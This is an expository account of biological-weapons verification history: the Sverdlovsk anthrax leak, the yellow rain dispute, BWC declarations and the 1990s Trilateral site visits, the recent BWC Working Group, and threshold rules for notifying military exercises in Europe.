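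The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, some of whom survived. It mapped each of the 66 where they had probably been during the day, placing most workers at their jobs and pensioners, night workers and people on vacation at home. Fifty-seven of these locations fell in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three other patients worked outside the strip but lived in it.

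The most useful cases for dating the release were five men who lived and worked outside the strip. All were reservists who had attended daytime classes at an army base inside it, starting on Monday, 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, so if the men had caught the disease at the base, the release must have happened between those dates. According to weather records from the city's airport, the wind blew along the strip in this period only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings had the wind in that direction.

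Sheep and cattle died of anthrax in six villages south of the city, all along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometers from Compound 19. The first animals with a documented diagnosis died on 5 April.

Contaminated meat could explain a cluster at a factory that sold it, but buyers would have carried it to different places, so it would not explain why the factory workers, pensioners, visiting reservists and distant sheep fell in a line that matched the wind on one day. Russian pathologists who had done the autopsies had also just published evidence that the dead had inhaled the spores. The deaths had gone on for weeks, but earlier experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for a long time before causing illness. The last fatal case in Sverdlovsk began about 40 days after the release, and a second wave from meat was not needed to explain it.

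A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have done the most harm right beside it. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it drifts. By their calculation, the dose along the center of the plume fell 40-fold between 300 meters and three kilometers downwind, but the total dose across its full width fell only fourfold, so the plume could still infect many people far from the source. They could not explain why nobody under 24 had caught the disease by inhalation, and they interviewed nobody inside Compound 19. These gaps only slightly weaken the case for an airborne release.

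The Convention lets members grow anthrax to test vaccines, so a leak did not by itself prove that the Soviet Union had broken it. The amount released bears on that question, but it could not be determined from the map. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. The low figure assumes that susceptibility varies so much that nine spores would kill 2% of the people who inhaled them. American intelligence analysts thought the release must have involved pounds, and William Patrick, a former American weapons scientist, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. The better evidence of a violation came from people who had worked in the Soviet program, who, according to Wampler and Blanton, traced the leak to maintenance staff who had failed to replace a filter on a vent at an anthrax production plant.

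The Russian military never accepted any of this. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev told an interviewer that he had compared three explanations by computer and that sabotage meant to discredit the institute scored highest. In *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve (2001) blamed anthrax strains from South Africa and North America.

The 13 years of argument helped the Soviet weapons program. Yeltsin said that after the accident Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the defense minister to scrap the production site, but that the laboratories moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton report that Moscow replaced the lost capacity with a larger plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, able to make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. According to internal documents that Hoffman (2010) published, Soviet leaders were still debating the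 cover-up in 1989 and later, when a defector was already talking in Britain.

### Yellow rain

The other accusation began with refugees from Laos. The CIA had recruited many Hmong, a highland people, to fight the Lao and Vietnamese communists, who attacked the Hmong after winning the war in 1975. Hmong who escaped to Thailand said aircraft had dropped a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people vomit blood. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, reports that by the end of 1981 the allegations covered 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos, and 124 attacks and 981 deaths in Cambodia, where resistance forces were fighting a Vietnamese invasion.

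American chemists had found no known chemical weapon in samples from refugees. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, an Army toxicologist, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins made by molds that grow on grain. A University of Minnesota laboratory then tested leaves and stems from Cambodia for them and reported finding three. On 13 September, before any independent laboratory had repeated the test, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare and accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins.

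No one examined the yellow material closely until January 1982, when a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defense laboratory, put a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, count at least 100 samples that government and other scientists later examined, all of them mostly pollen. In November, American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen so that the toxin would lodge in the lungs, and Watson called the result a "very clever, clever mixture".

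Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, made that hard to believe. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mix, even on the same leaf. A weapon from a Soviet factory should have been more uniform. The grains were also hollow, as pollen is after a bee has digested it. At an April 1983 workshop that Meselson had helped to organize, Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, identified the spots as bee droppings.

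Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert went to Thailand in March 1984 to find out whether Asian honeybees produced showers of droppings that witnesses could mistake for a spray. While they were there, a swarm flying too high to be seen easily dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes. The next month an American government team saw similar showers, one of which fell on the team's doctor. Chinese scientists had described the same thing in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu province called it yellow rain and feared that aircraft were spraying them with poison.

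Bee droppings could still have had toxin on them, so the laboratory results mattered too. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes in any. Porton Down tested about 70 samples, including blood and urine, and found none. Swedish and French defense laboratories also found none. Minnesota had reported its highest level, 143 parts per million, in one sample, but neither the Army laboratory nor Porton Down could find the toxin in its own portion of that sample.

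Meselson and Robinson suspect contamination. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same toxins for years, and traces left on glassware can ruin a test that measures parts per million or billion. The laboratory had said it found the toxins only in samples from alleged attacks, but an internal Army report of 1987 listed positive results for 24 of 146 people the laboratory had tested as controls.

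The interviews were weak as well. In 1979 an Army team used interpreters who had picked out only refugees who said they had seen attacks, and one of the team's first questions was "How was your health prior to this incident?" From late 1983 the joint State and Defense Department team that had seen the bee showers rechecked the accounts. One man who had described seeing attacks now said he had only heard about them. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks had supposedly taken place had never seen one.

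Defenders of the charge had replies, which Tucker sets out. The government laboratories had mostly tested samples that Minnesota had not, and had tested them months later. A US Naval Research Laboratory scientist had found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. Defenders also cited defectors' accounts and intercepted communications. But if the toxins decay that quickly, Minnesota's highest reading is hard to explain, because the sample was already seven months old when it arrived. Powder scraped off a leaf might keep better than toxin on a living one. The blood results are harder to defend, since the toxin's main breakdown product is detectable in monkeys' blood for only about six hours and the refugees had walked for weeks before anyone took samples. Investigators also never recovered a shell or bomb fragment with toxin on it.

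The public evidence gives little reason to believe anyone used these toxins, though some of the intelligence remains secret and Tucker still treated the case in 2001 as a lasting Cold War mystery. Meselson and Robinson do accept that Lao and Vietnamese forces may have used tear gas and similar agents.

In December 1980 the UN General Assembly voted 78 to 17 to set up a neutral group of experts to investigate the yellow rain allegations, but Laos and Vietnam refused to let them in. The experts relied on refugee interviews, and in December 1982 they reported that the allegations were unproven but that they could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. Both sides could accept that wording. Barry Erlick, an American defense analyst who believed the charge, thought the Soviets had learned that they could use toxins with impunity because they could block a UN inquiry. If he was wrong about the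 toxins, Laos and Vietnam had kept out the investigators best placed to clear them.

Without a binding finding, governments mostly sided with their allies. Britain declared full support for the American charge in December 1982, eleven months after its own laboratory had found the pollen. France announced "firm and convincing evidence" in 1983. Australia, an American ally whose scientists had also found pollen, was openly skeptical. In November 1985 the State and Defense Department team told Washington that the information on yellow rain was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this, and outsiders learned of it only by requesting the team's telegrams under the Freedom of Information Act. The president's yearly reports to Congress went on repeating the charge, as Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) pointed out in *Yellow Rain*.

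The Reagan administration had presented Sverdlovsk and yellow rain together as proof that Moscow was breaking the Convention, so people who saw the yellow rain evidence fail had less reason to believe the Sverdlovsk accusation, which was true. Wampler and Blanton think that failure probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, since both charges came from the same intelligence agencies. By 1988 those agencies were having trouble persuading the American scientists who followed the subject most closely that the Soviet Union had a huge secret program, even though it did.

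### Consultation without investigators

The review conferences of 1986 and 1991 gave Article V a procedure. Any member can ask another to clarify its conduct. If a member demands a formal meeting, the others must hold an informal one within 30 days and the formal one within 60, but those attending have no power to inspect.

Cuba was the first to use it, in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping crop pests from an aircraft that crossed the island the previous October. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to mark his position for another plane. Cuba asked for an investigation, and the United States objected. That December, the meeting's chairman reported that he could reach no definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technical and time had passed. The two governments let the matter drop. The process had modest success in managing the dispute but did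 not establish whether the accusation was true.

Russia's 2022 case, brought four months after it invaded Ukraine, concerned American-funded research in Ukrainian laboratories, and the accusations changed over time. Some documents that Russia circulated as secret had been public for years, including on the website of the US embassy in Kyiv. Ukraine and the United States had also described such projects in their regular reports to other members. When Ukrainian scientists destroyed dangerous germs after the invasion, on the World Health Organization's advice, Russia presented this as the destruction of evidence. The two can look alike to an outsider, so it helps to have an inspector who can examine records and question staff. The UN's disarmament office told the Security Council that it had no sign of any violation.

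The meeting in Geneva that August and September ended without consensus, because the Convention's members almost always need unanimity to act and Russia was one of them. Moscow then asked the Security Council under Article VI to set up an investigating commission of Council members, which would have put both the accuser and the accused on the panel. The resolution needed nine votes in favor and failed that November, when only China voted with Russia.

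An accusation of this kind carries little risk for the accuser. Russia did not have to convince an inspector, and no official body could formally clear Ukraine or the United States. In 2018 Georgia invited other members to examine a public health laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia accused of similar violations. Russia refused to take part because such visits have no formal standing under the Convention.

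## Declarations and site visits controlled by the inspected side

Russia could ignore Georgia's invitation because the Convention still had no inspectors. Members had begun trying to make up for this in 1986, when they agreed to exchange yearly declarations. From January 1991, American and British experts also visited some of the Soviet laboratories that Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector, had described. Outsiders learned something from both measures, but the government under suspicion controlled most of what they saw.

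### The yearly forms

Members agreed on the first declaration forms at the 1986 review conference and added more at the next one, in 1991.

| Form | Agreed | What members report |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | 1986 | Laboratories with the highest level of biological containment |
| A, part 2 | 1991 | Biological defense programs and where they do their work |
| B | 1986 | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
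| C | 1986 | How they encourage scientists to publish their results |
| D | 1986, dropped in 2011 | Contacts between scientists, such as conferences |
| E | 1991 | Laws and regulations that put the Convention into effect |
| F | 1991 | Past offensive and defensive research programs, back to 1946 |
| G | 1991 | Plants that make licensed human vaccines |

A member with nothing new to report can tick a box saying so. The forms are only politically binding, and their categories leave large gaps. No form covers an ordinary fermentation plant, so a government hiding a weapons program could leave out factories like Biopreparat's standby plants without the omission showing in its declaration.

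The Soviet Union sent its first return on 13 October 1987. According to Leitenberg, it listed five laboratories under the Defense Ministry, in Leningrad, Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. This revealed little, because American analysts already knew about the Sverdlovsk site and the Convention permits defensive laboratories. Biopreparat stayed hidden until 1989, and Leitenberg credits its exposure to both that year's Soviet return and Pasechnik. The returns therefore helped, but without Pasechnik foreign governments would have had little reason to suspect that a civilian institute of applied microbiology was developing weapons.

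After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia had to describe the old Soviet program on Form F. It sent its account in 1992, the year of Yeltsin's admission, and American officials complained that parts of it were a step back from what the Soviet Union had declared in 1988. That September, Russia promised the United States and Britain that it would clarify the account. Its April 1994 declaration added nothing about past offensive work.

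The form was partly at fault. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the visits to Soviet and Russian laboratories, points out in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by the London research group VERTIC, that Form F only requires members to account for research and development. A government can fill it in truthfully and still leave out how much anthrax it produced, how it put the anthrax into weapons and where it stored the weapons.

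Democracies have reportedly left things out too. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that secret American research on germ warfare was testing the limits of the Convention. Diplomats told Jenni Rissanen, who followed the Geneva talks for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, that the United States had not reported the work in its yearly declarations. Rissanen could not check this because the declarations were not public. Some members, including the United States, have since published theirs, but most declarations are still open only to other members.

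In most years, fewer than half of the members sent in a form, though about 60% did for 2024. A small health ministry may have nobody with the time to survey the country's laboratories, and a country with no high-containment laboratory or biological defense program may see little point in reporting that, so secrecy is probably not the main reason for the gaps.

Nobody has the job of checking the returns. The Implementation Support Unit has had three permanent staff members since members created it in 2006, plus a fourth post for 2023 to 2027. It can help governments fill in the forms and count how many are returned, but it has no mandate to check whether they are true. A member that doubts another's return can raise the matter under Article V, as Cuba and Russia did with their accusations, but there would still be no investigators to look into it.

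### Four institutes in January 1991

In 1990, under pressure from Bush and Thatcher, Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit places connected with Biopreparat. Kelly describes the offer as unreserved, but officials then negotiated the number of sites, the length of each visit, the size of the team, what visitors could record, which vaccinations they needed and the boundaries of each site. They also agreed in advance which institutes the team would see. The Soviet side used the delay to clean up and to prepare a cover story for each place.

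The visitors chose four institutes that Pasechnik knew well, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. Their team had at most 15 people, including interpreters and support staff, and little experience of verification. Kelly calls it the first team to carry out inspections for biological weapons, apart from some visits in West Germany in the 1950s and 1960s.

At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and the rooms with the main aerosol test chambers. In these sealed chambers, scientists spread germs as a mist to measure how well they survive or infect animals. Kelly calls the excuse spurious, but it was clever, because an unprotected visitor can catch plague in a plague laboratory. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber built for explosions. Vaccine researchers have some use for an ordinary aerosol chamber, but it is much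 harder to think of a peaceful reason to test whether bacteria survive a bomb blast.

At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff told the visitors that the institute was doing research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. By then, only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta were supposed to hold the virus. The officials could not properly explain why it was at Koltsovo, or why scientists were working on viruses of the same family in a chamber that could withstand explosions.

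Pasechnik had worked at the Leningrad institute, so the visitors knew what to look for. Their hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. The machines were more likely used to grind dried germs into particles small enough to reach the lungs. The hosts also misrepresented the institute's work on plague.

Most of the detail comes from Kelly, who worked for the British government, and the teams' own reports are still secret. But Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, went on the visits as a member of the Soviet delegation, and after defecting in 1992 he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors before and during the visits.

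### American sites in exchange

By the first technical meetings in late 1990, Soviet officials were saying that they expected return visits. Kelly saw practical reasons for this. Soviet leaders needed to keep the arrangement from looking like a humiliation at home, and the directors of secret institutes would accept foreign visitors more easily if their own side could make visits too.

Soviet experts visited the United States in December 1991, in the last weeks of the Soviet Union. (Leitenberg dates the trip to mid-1992 but also says it coincided with the Soviet Union's dissolution, which fits Kelly's date better.) They chose four sites, three of which had been part of the American weapons program before Nixon ended it. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas they saw decaying storage bunkers, old fermenters and abandoned equipment for filling weapons. At Fort Detrick in Maryland they found partly dismantled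 test chambers and equipment that could produce germs on a small scale. The outdoor test grids at Dugway in Utah still worked, and the United States had used them for defensive tests around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The fourth site was a Pennsylvania plant that made vaccines for the military.

The Soviet delegation concluded that the United States had kept a weapons capability in storage. Kelly dismisses this as an obvious attempt to match Western accusations, and the equipment was decades old. But the delegation had seen real fermenters and filling lines, and anyone in Moscow who already believed that the Americans had never ended their weapons program could take these as proof.

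Kelly thinks reciprocity did much to undermine the process. It makes sense in most arms control, where both sides have weapons and each wants to see the other's. But here the United States and Britain had evidence against one country and wanted something like a challenge inspection, which is one-sided by nature. Once the visits became an exchange, Moscow could make counter-accusations, and each round put Western sites under the same scrutiny as Soviet ones. By the end, the Soviet and Russian side had opened seven sites and the United States and Britain had opened eight.

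Kelly thinks tougher negotiators might have avoided this by challenging the unfounded accusations, but admits reciprocity would have been hard to escape. Reciprocity also kept the visits going, and without it there might have been only one round.

### The Trilateral Statement

The 1991 visits left both sides dissatisfied. The Western team could not work with documents, quarreled with its hosts over taking samples and ran out of time to investigate the most important questions. In 1992 new information from defectors suggested that the illegal work was continuing, including at the Leningrad institute, and on 22 August the British foreign secretary and the American deputy secretary of state formally protested to the Russian government. Officials of the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and issued a Joint Statement on Biological Weapons a few days later.

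In the Trilateral Statement, Russia declared that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines, closed its test site and dissolved the Defense Ministry department responsible. It also reported halving the staff of its military biological programs and cutting their research funding by 30%. Leitenberg notes that Yeltsin and an adviser had promised in February to stop the weapons research altogether and give it no budget. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets.

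The three governments planned six working groups, on subjects from cooperation in biological defense to new work for former weapons plants. Kelly reports that only the visits to non-military sites happened, mainly because the negotiators soon became absorbed in the rules for visiting military sites.

| Date | Visitors | Places |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Americans and British | Institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
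| December 1991 | Soviets, with British observers | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and the Pennsylvania vaccine plant |
| November 1992 | American and British observers | Leningrad institute (by then in St. Petersburg), for a Russian inquiry |
| October 1993 | Americans and British | Veterinary virology institute at Pokrov; chemical plant at Berdsk |
| January 1994 | Americans and British | Chemical plant at Omutninsk; Obolensk again |
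| February 1994 | Russians | Pfizer sites at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut; Plum Island animal disease center, New York |
| March 1994 | Russians | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

In November 1992, a commission of senior Russian academics investigated whether Pasechnik's old institute was breaking the Convention. Yeltsin had ordered the inquiry. Although Russia had invited the Americans and British to watch, they asked the questions while the commission listened. The academics concluded that nothing improper was going on. The observers left frustrated by both the shallow inquiry and the work they had seen.

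In May 1993 the parties agreed on more detailed rules. Hosts had to brief the visitors on a site's current work and products and provide staff who had permission to talk about the past. The rules also introduced managed access and limited recordings and samples. Visitors were to give 24 hours' notice, and they often announced a Monday visit on the Friday before to allow for travel.

### What counted as a site

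Each round of visits covered four sites, so the definition of a site affected how much the visitors could see. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their locations with other organizations that the Americans and British also wanted to see. A geographical definition would have let the team go anywhere inside the fence, and a functional one would have covered any building that did connected work. The visits instead used a legal definition, which counted each organization as a separate site even where two stood side by side. Russian officials offered to open the neighboring buildings if the visitors gave up another site on their list. At Pokrov, they denied that the institute was connected to a related research institute.

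At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors still found signs of work from after 1975, including large-scale production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, room for equipment to fill weapons, and stricter containment than the current work required. A vaccine plant has no obvious need for buildings that can survive an attack. American officials said in 1994 that much of this infrastructure had "no commercial purpose" and kept its links to the Russian military.

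Russia's military biological sites stayed closed. Alibekov and others had described the military institutes as the center of the program, and Kelly regards Biopreparat as an outer layer that gave the program respectability, expertise and technology. At a summit in May 1995, Russia agreed in principle to open the military sites, with visits due that August, but none had taken place by May 1996, when Leitenberg was writing.

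### Pfizer and Liverpool

The Russian visits of February 1994 included two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. One of them, at Vigo, was a wartime plant where the US government had prepared to produce anthrax and fill weapons with it. The Russian team confirmed this history and that all the equipment dated from the 1940s. The other, at Groton, was part of Pfizer's working business, and the company was so worried about its commercial information that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene personally before it would let the Russians in.

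Kelly does not think the visits put any trade secrets at real risk, and says the company handled them professionally once it had agreed to them. But the dispute alarmed the whole American drug industry, whose opposition contributed years later to the United States' rejection of an inspection protocol for the Convention.

The Liverpool visit in March went much better. The Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax. The company had packaged an anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War, but had since stopped. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry helped it prepare, and it gave the Russians the access they asked for and showed that it had never done anything the Convention forbids. One British visit is limited evidence, but it suggests that a private company can get through an inspection if it has help and nothing to hide.

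Kelly notes the irony that the short-notice rule surprised the side that was not under suspicion. The Russian sites belonged to the government, which could clearly prepare them for a visit, while the American companies were private and had far less warning in practice.

### How the visits ended

The three governments met in London in April 1994 to agree on "Rules of the Road" for future visits. The rules limited visits to two days and kept visitors from seeing every part of a location. Both sides also had to agree on a visit's objectives beforehand, so a host could object to a question before anyone had traveled. At the same meeting, the Americans and British gave confidential accounts of their own former weapons programs, but Russia gave none. Russia made a presentation in Moscow that October, but it fell well short of what the other two had expected.

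New disputes then arose over sites that had been active before 1975 and sites in other former Soviet republics, and the three governments could not agree on how to reach the latter. The last step was a letter in April 1996 from Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the American secretary of state, which nobody in Washington answered.

The United States shares the blame for the collapse, which Kelly attributes to a lack of will on all sides. Washington and London had other business with Moscow in the mid-1990s, much of it more likely to succeed, and the weapons question would have needed constant attention from presidents and prime ministers.

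### What the visits achieved

The teams found physical evidence, such as explosive test chambers and hardened production halls, that matched Pasechnik's descriptions of the places they visited. This made the rest of Pasechnik's account more believable, although the teams did not find a weapon or any other single piece of decisive proof.

Kelly also credits the process with encouraging Yeltsin's admission. Yeltsin made it in the first months of 1992, before the Trilateral Statement, so only the 1991 visits and the diplomatic pressure around them could have had that effect. The Soviet Union had reserved the right under the 1925 Geneva Protocol to answer a germ attack in kind, and the process may also have helped persuade Yeltsin to give up that right.

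After the visits, Obolensk destroyed or dismantled some facilities and equipment, and the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk changed some of their work. Kelly was unsure how much of this to credit to the visits. Russia's economy was collapsing and the institutes needed paying customers, which was reason enough to switch to civilian products. Many of the senior directors who had run the illegal work were still in charge in 2002, which Kelly took as a sign that the government was not serious about ending the program.

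Western experts also disagreed about what they had seen. By 2002 some thought the Russian program was still running, others that it was dormant, and others that Russia could no longer revive it. Kelly blames the disagreement partly on the missing Russian account. Without one, analysts had to fill the gaps with other intelligence, and their political views influenced how they did it.

Managed access made matters worse in this case, although the same techniques did no harm in Liverpool. When a host covers a machine or closes a door, visitors have to decide whether the secret is legitimate. They judge by everything else the host has told them, and these hosts had said that the mills were for grinding salt. Kelly concludes that limiting access works only when cooperation is otherwise good, and that a host who abuses it can leave visitors more suspicious than when they arrived.

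Kelly did not expect any existing method to show whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. The nearest comparison was the UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, many of which Kelly led. Those inspections had far stronger powers, and Kelly doubted that governments would ever agree to anything like them for Russia. Kelly thought only a full Russian account of past and current work could settle the question.

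### Another attempt in Geneva

For two decades after the inspection protocol failed in 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. Its mandate covered both the declaration forms and "compliance and verification". The group had 15 meeting days a year and decided by consensus.

The BWC Working Group moved slowly. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), one of a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, many members hoped in 2024 to hold a special conference the next year to create two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation. Russia stopped the plan near the end of that December's session by reading the group's mandate differently from the plan's supporters. The December 2025 session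 was meant to finish the work but closed without a final report, though CBW Events reported that delegates had agreed on about half the text.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), from that October, set out the chairman's proposals for the forms, which were mostly about getting more members to submit them. Nothing in this section would have made anyone responsible for checking a return. Governments that struggled with the paperwork could submit partial returns for the time being. The Implementation Support Unit would train officials, improve the electronic forms and run a network of volunteer experts, and its permanent staff would grow to seven. Members would review the forms themselves every five years, starting in 2027. The unit would also publish factual information about who reports and on what, to show trends.

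The chairman proposed another working group on verification. It would study on-site and off-site methods, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate accusations quickly, and whether the Convention needs its own agency. It would also have to weigh any investigation against national security and commercial secrets, the two concerns that had limited the visits of the 1990s. It would report to the review conference due in 2032, or to a special conference before then. On that schedule, members might not choose their first verification measures until 60 years after signing the ban.

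In February 2026 members agreed that the new group should exist but argued about its task. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes an American proposal to limit verification to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to disarm. Many delegations objected, and some wanted verification to cover the whole Convention, including its promises of scientific cooperation. Delegates also disagreed about a reference to "possible legally-binding measures", because some thought that no voluntary system could be effective.

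Members argued separately over whether to list past proposals for changing the forms. Russia wanted the group to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad, which fits its accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected to the draft report in recent sessions, although the United States also held out on several points in the August talks.

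The group settled the section on the forms, paragraph 13, on 21 August 2026, the last day of that session. Peru had drafted a compromise between members who wanted to change the forms and members who preferred other voluntary steps. The United States and Iran both asked for more time. Australia's small delegation had not been able to attend every meeting and also needed to study the text, but it withdrew its reservation that afternoon.

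Delegates also accepted nearly all of the sub-paragraphs on what the verification group should discuss, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). By then they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the whole report. This figure overstates the group's progress, because the remaining text included some of the hardest disputes. NTI singled out the rules on when a country may refuse to export biological materials and equipment. All the agreed text was also provisional, so members could go back on any paragraph if the whole report failed.

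In a farewell speech that day, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned the group that if it failed, "We will go back to square one." He said this meant 2021, before the working group existed.

The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining issues. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the Convention still has no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

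## Staying under the threshold: notifying military exercises

The European rules on military exercises depend on the number of soldiers taking part. A government has to announce an exercise once it reaches a certain size, and at a larger size it also has to invite foreign officers to watch. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, argue about what a laboratory is for, which nobody can measure.

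Some threshold is unavoidable, because armies train every week and foreign ministries don't want a notice each time a company goes to a rifle range. But governments can plan around a published number. If the rule starts at 13,000 troops, a general planning an exercise of 13,500 can leave out 600 and keep foreigners away with almost no loss to the training. The general could also run two exercises of 6,750 side by side, much as an AI company might divide a training run to stay under a limit on computation. Other governments then see a figure just below the threshold and have to guess whether the planners are being honest.

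### Helsinki, 1975

The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975 agreed to give 21 days' notice of any maneuver with more than 25,000 troops. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* notes that on Soviet territory this applied only within 250 kilometers of the European borders. Hosts could decide whether to invite observers. The Final Act's *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* describes the arrangement as resting on "a voluntary basis".

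The Final Act required notice of maneuvers but only encouraged notice of troop movements. Each year the United States flew soldiers to West Germany to practice reinforcing NATO, an exercise called Reforger. According to Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a Washington group that gets government documents declassified, State and Defense Department advisers believed that they would not have to notify Moscow if they described Reforger as a "military movement". Soviet officials were more forthcoming at first. In a 1977 paper, State Department officials noted the Soviets' "vigorous approach" to notification but suspected that Moscow wanted a bargaining chip for the next conference, in Belgrade. Another American paper posted by Unredacted notes that the Soviet news agency TASS gave these measures nearly a full page of the four and a half it spent on the entire Final Act.

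According to the blog, Washington probably also did not notify Moscow of the 1983 exercises, but this is a guess because the cables from that year were still secret when the blog was written. The exercises involved about 40,000 troops and ended with Able Archer, which alarmed Soviet leaders. Notice of the troops would have helped only a little. Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practice procedures while few soldiers leave their barracks, so a rule based on troop numbers does not cover it.

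In July 1984 a British defense minister told Parliament that NATO countries invited observers to most of their major maneuvers, while the Warsaw Pact had not invited NATO observers to one since 1979 (Hansard 1984).

### Zapad-81

From 4 to 12 September 1981 the Soviet Union held a large exercise, Zapad-81 ("West-81"), in the Baltic Sea and in the military districts next to Poland. The independent trade union Solidarity was then challenging Poland's communist government. NATO governments thought Moscow was implicitly threatening force to influence the outcome, so the size of the exercise mattered more than usual.

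Moscow sent its notice on 14 August, exactly 21 days ahead. NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), a review that was confidential at the time, records that the notice left out the number of troops and the types of units, both of which the Final Act called for. Western diplomats asked the foreign and defense ministries in Moscow for these details, without success. The review gives no Soviet explanation. Moscow could have pointed to the "voluntary basis", but it evidently thought the rule applied to it, since it met the deadline to the day.

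A report that President Ronald Reagan sent to Congress in January 1984 concluded that the Soviet Union had violated its political commitment under the Final Act in its notice of Zapad-81 (Reagan Library, 1984). This finding was much stronger than the yellow rain charge, which the report repeated, because every signatory had received the notice and could see what was missing. But the signatories had no right to go and count the troops themselves.

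### Stockholm and Vienna

A new conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984. For 18 months the two sides argued over whether to adopt general declarations, as Moscow wanted, or specific measures. An agreement became possible in the summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspections. The threshold then became the main dispute in the last three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. NATO accepted higher numbers than it had wanted, and its military advisers did not expect the difference to matter much.

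The Stockholm rules covered all of Europe as far as the Urals. States had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. If an exercise involved at least 17,000 troops, they also had to invite observers from every other participating state. Each November they exchanged calendars of the coming year's exercises. They could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was on the calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had announced it two years ahead.

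The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) let a state that doubted another's compliance demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36, and it could not delay them by disputing their reasons. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to look around, on the ground or from the air. These inspections worked well in the last years of the Cold War, but no state had to accept more than three a year.

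Two provisions in the Stockholm text became important later. The threshold applied to troops in an exercise "conducted under a single operational command", so exercises under two different commands counted separately. If an exercise came as a surprise to the troops taking part, the host also had to notify other governments only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. This exception was reasonable, because a commander who wants to know whether a division can move overnight can't announce the test six weeks ahead.

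The Vienna Document of 1990 kept the core of these rules, and members revised it several times as armies shrank. According to The Strategist's *Zapad 2017*, the 2011 version requires states to give six weeks' notice of exercises with more than 9,000 troops and to invite observers to those with 13,000 or more. The rules for separate commands and surprise exercises have not changed.

### One force, three ways to declare it

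Suppose a government wants to exercise 40,000 soldiers near a border, with too few tanks to require notification on their own. It could declare one exercise, declare four exercises of 10,000 under four commanders, or call out all 40,000 without telling the troops in advance.

| Rules | One exercise of 40,000 | Four exercises of 10,000 | 40,000 called out without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days' notice; observers if the host wishes | Nothing | Notice as early as possible; observers if the host wishes |
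| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days' notice; observers | Nothing | Notice at the start; observers only after 72 hours |
| Vienna, 2011 | 42 days' notice; observers | 42 days' notice of each; no observers | Notice at the start; observers only after 72 hours |

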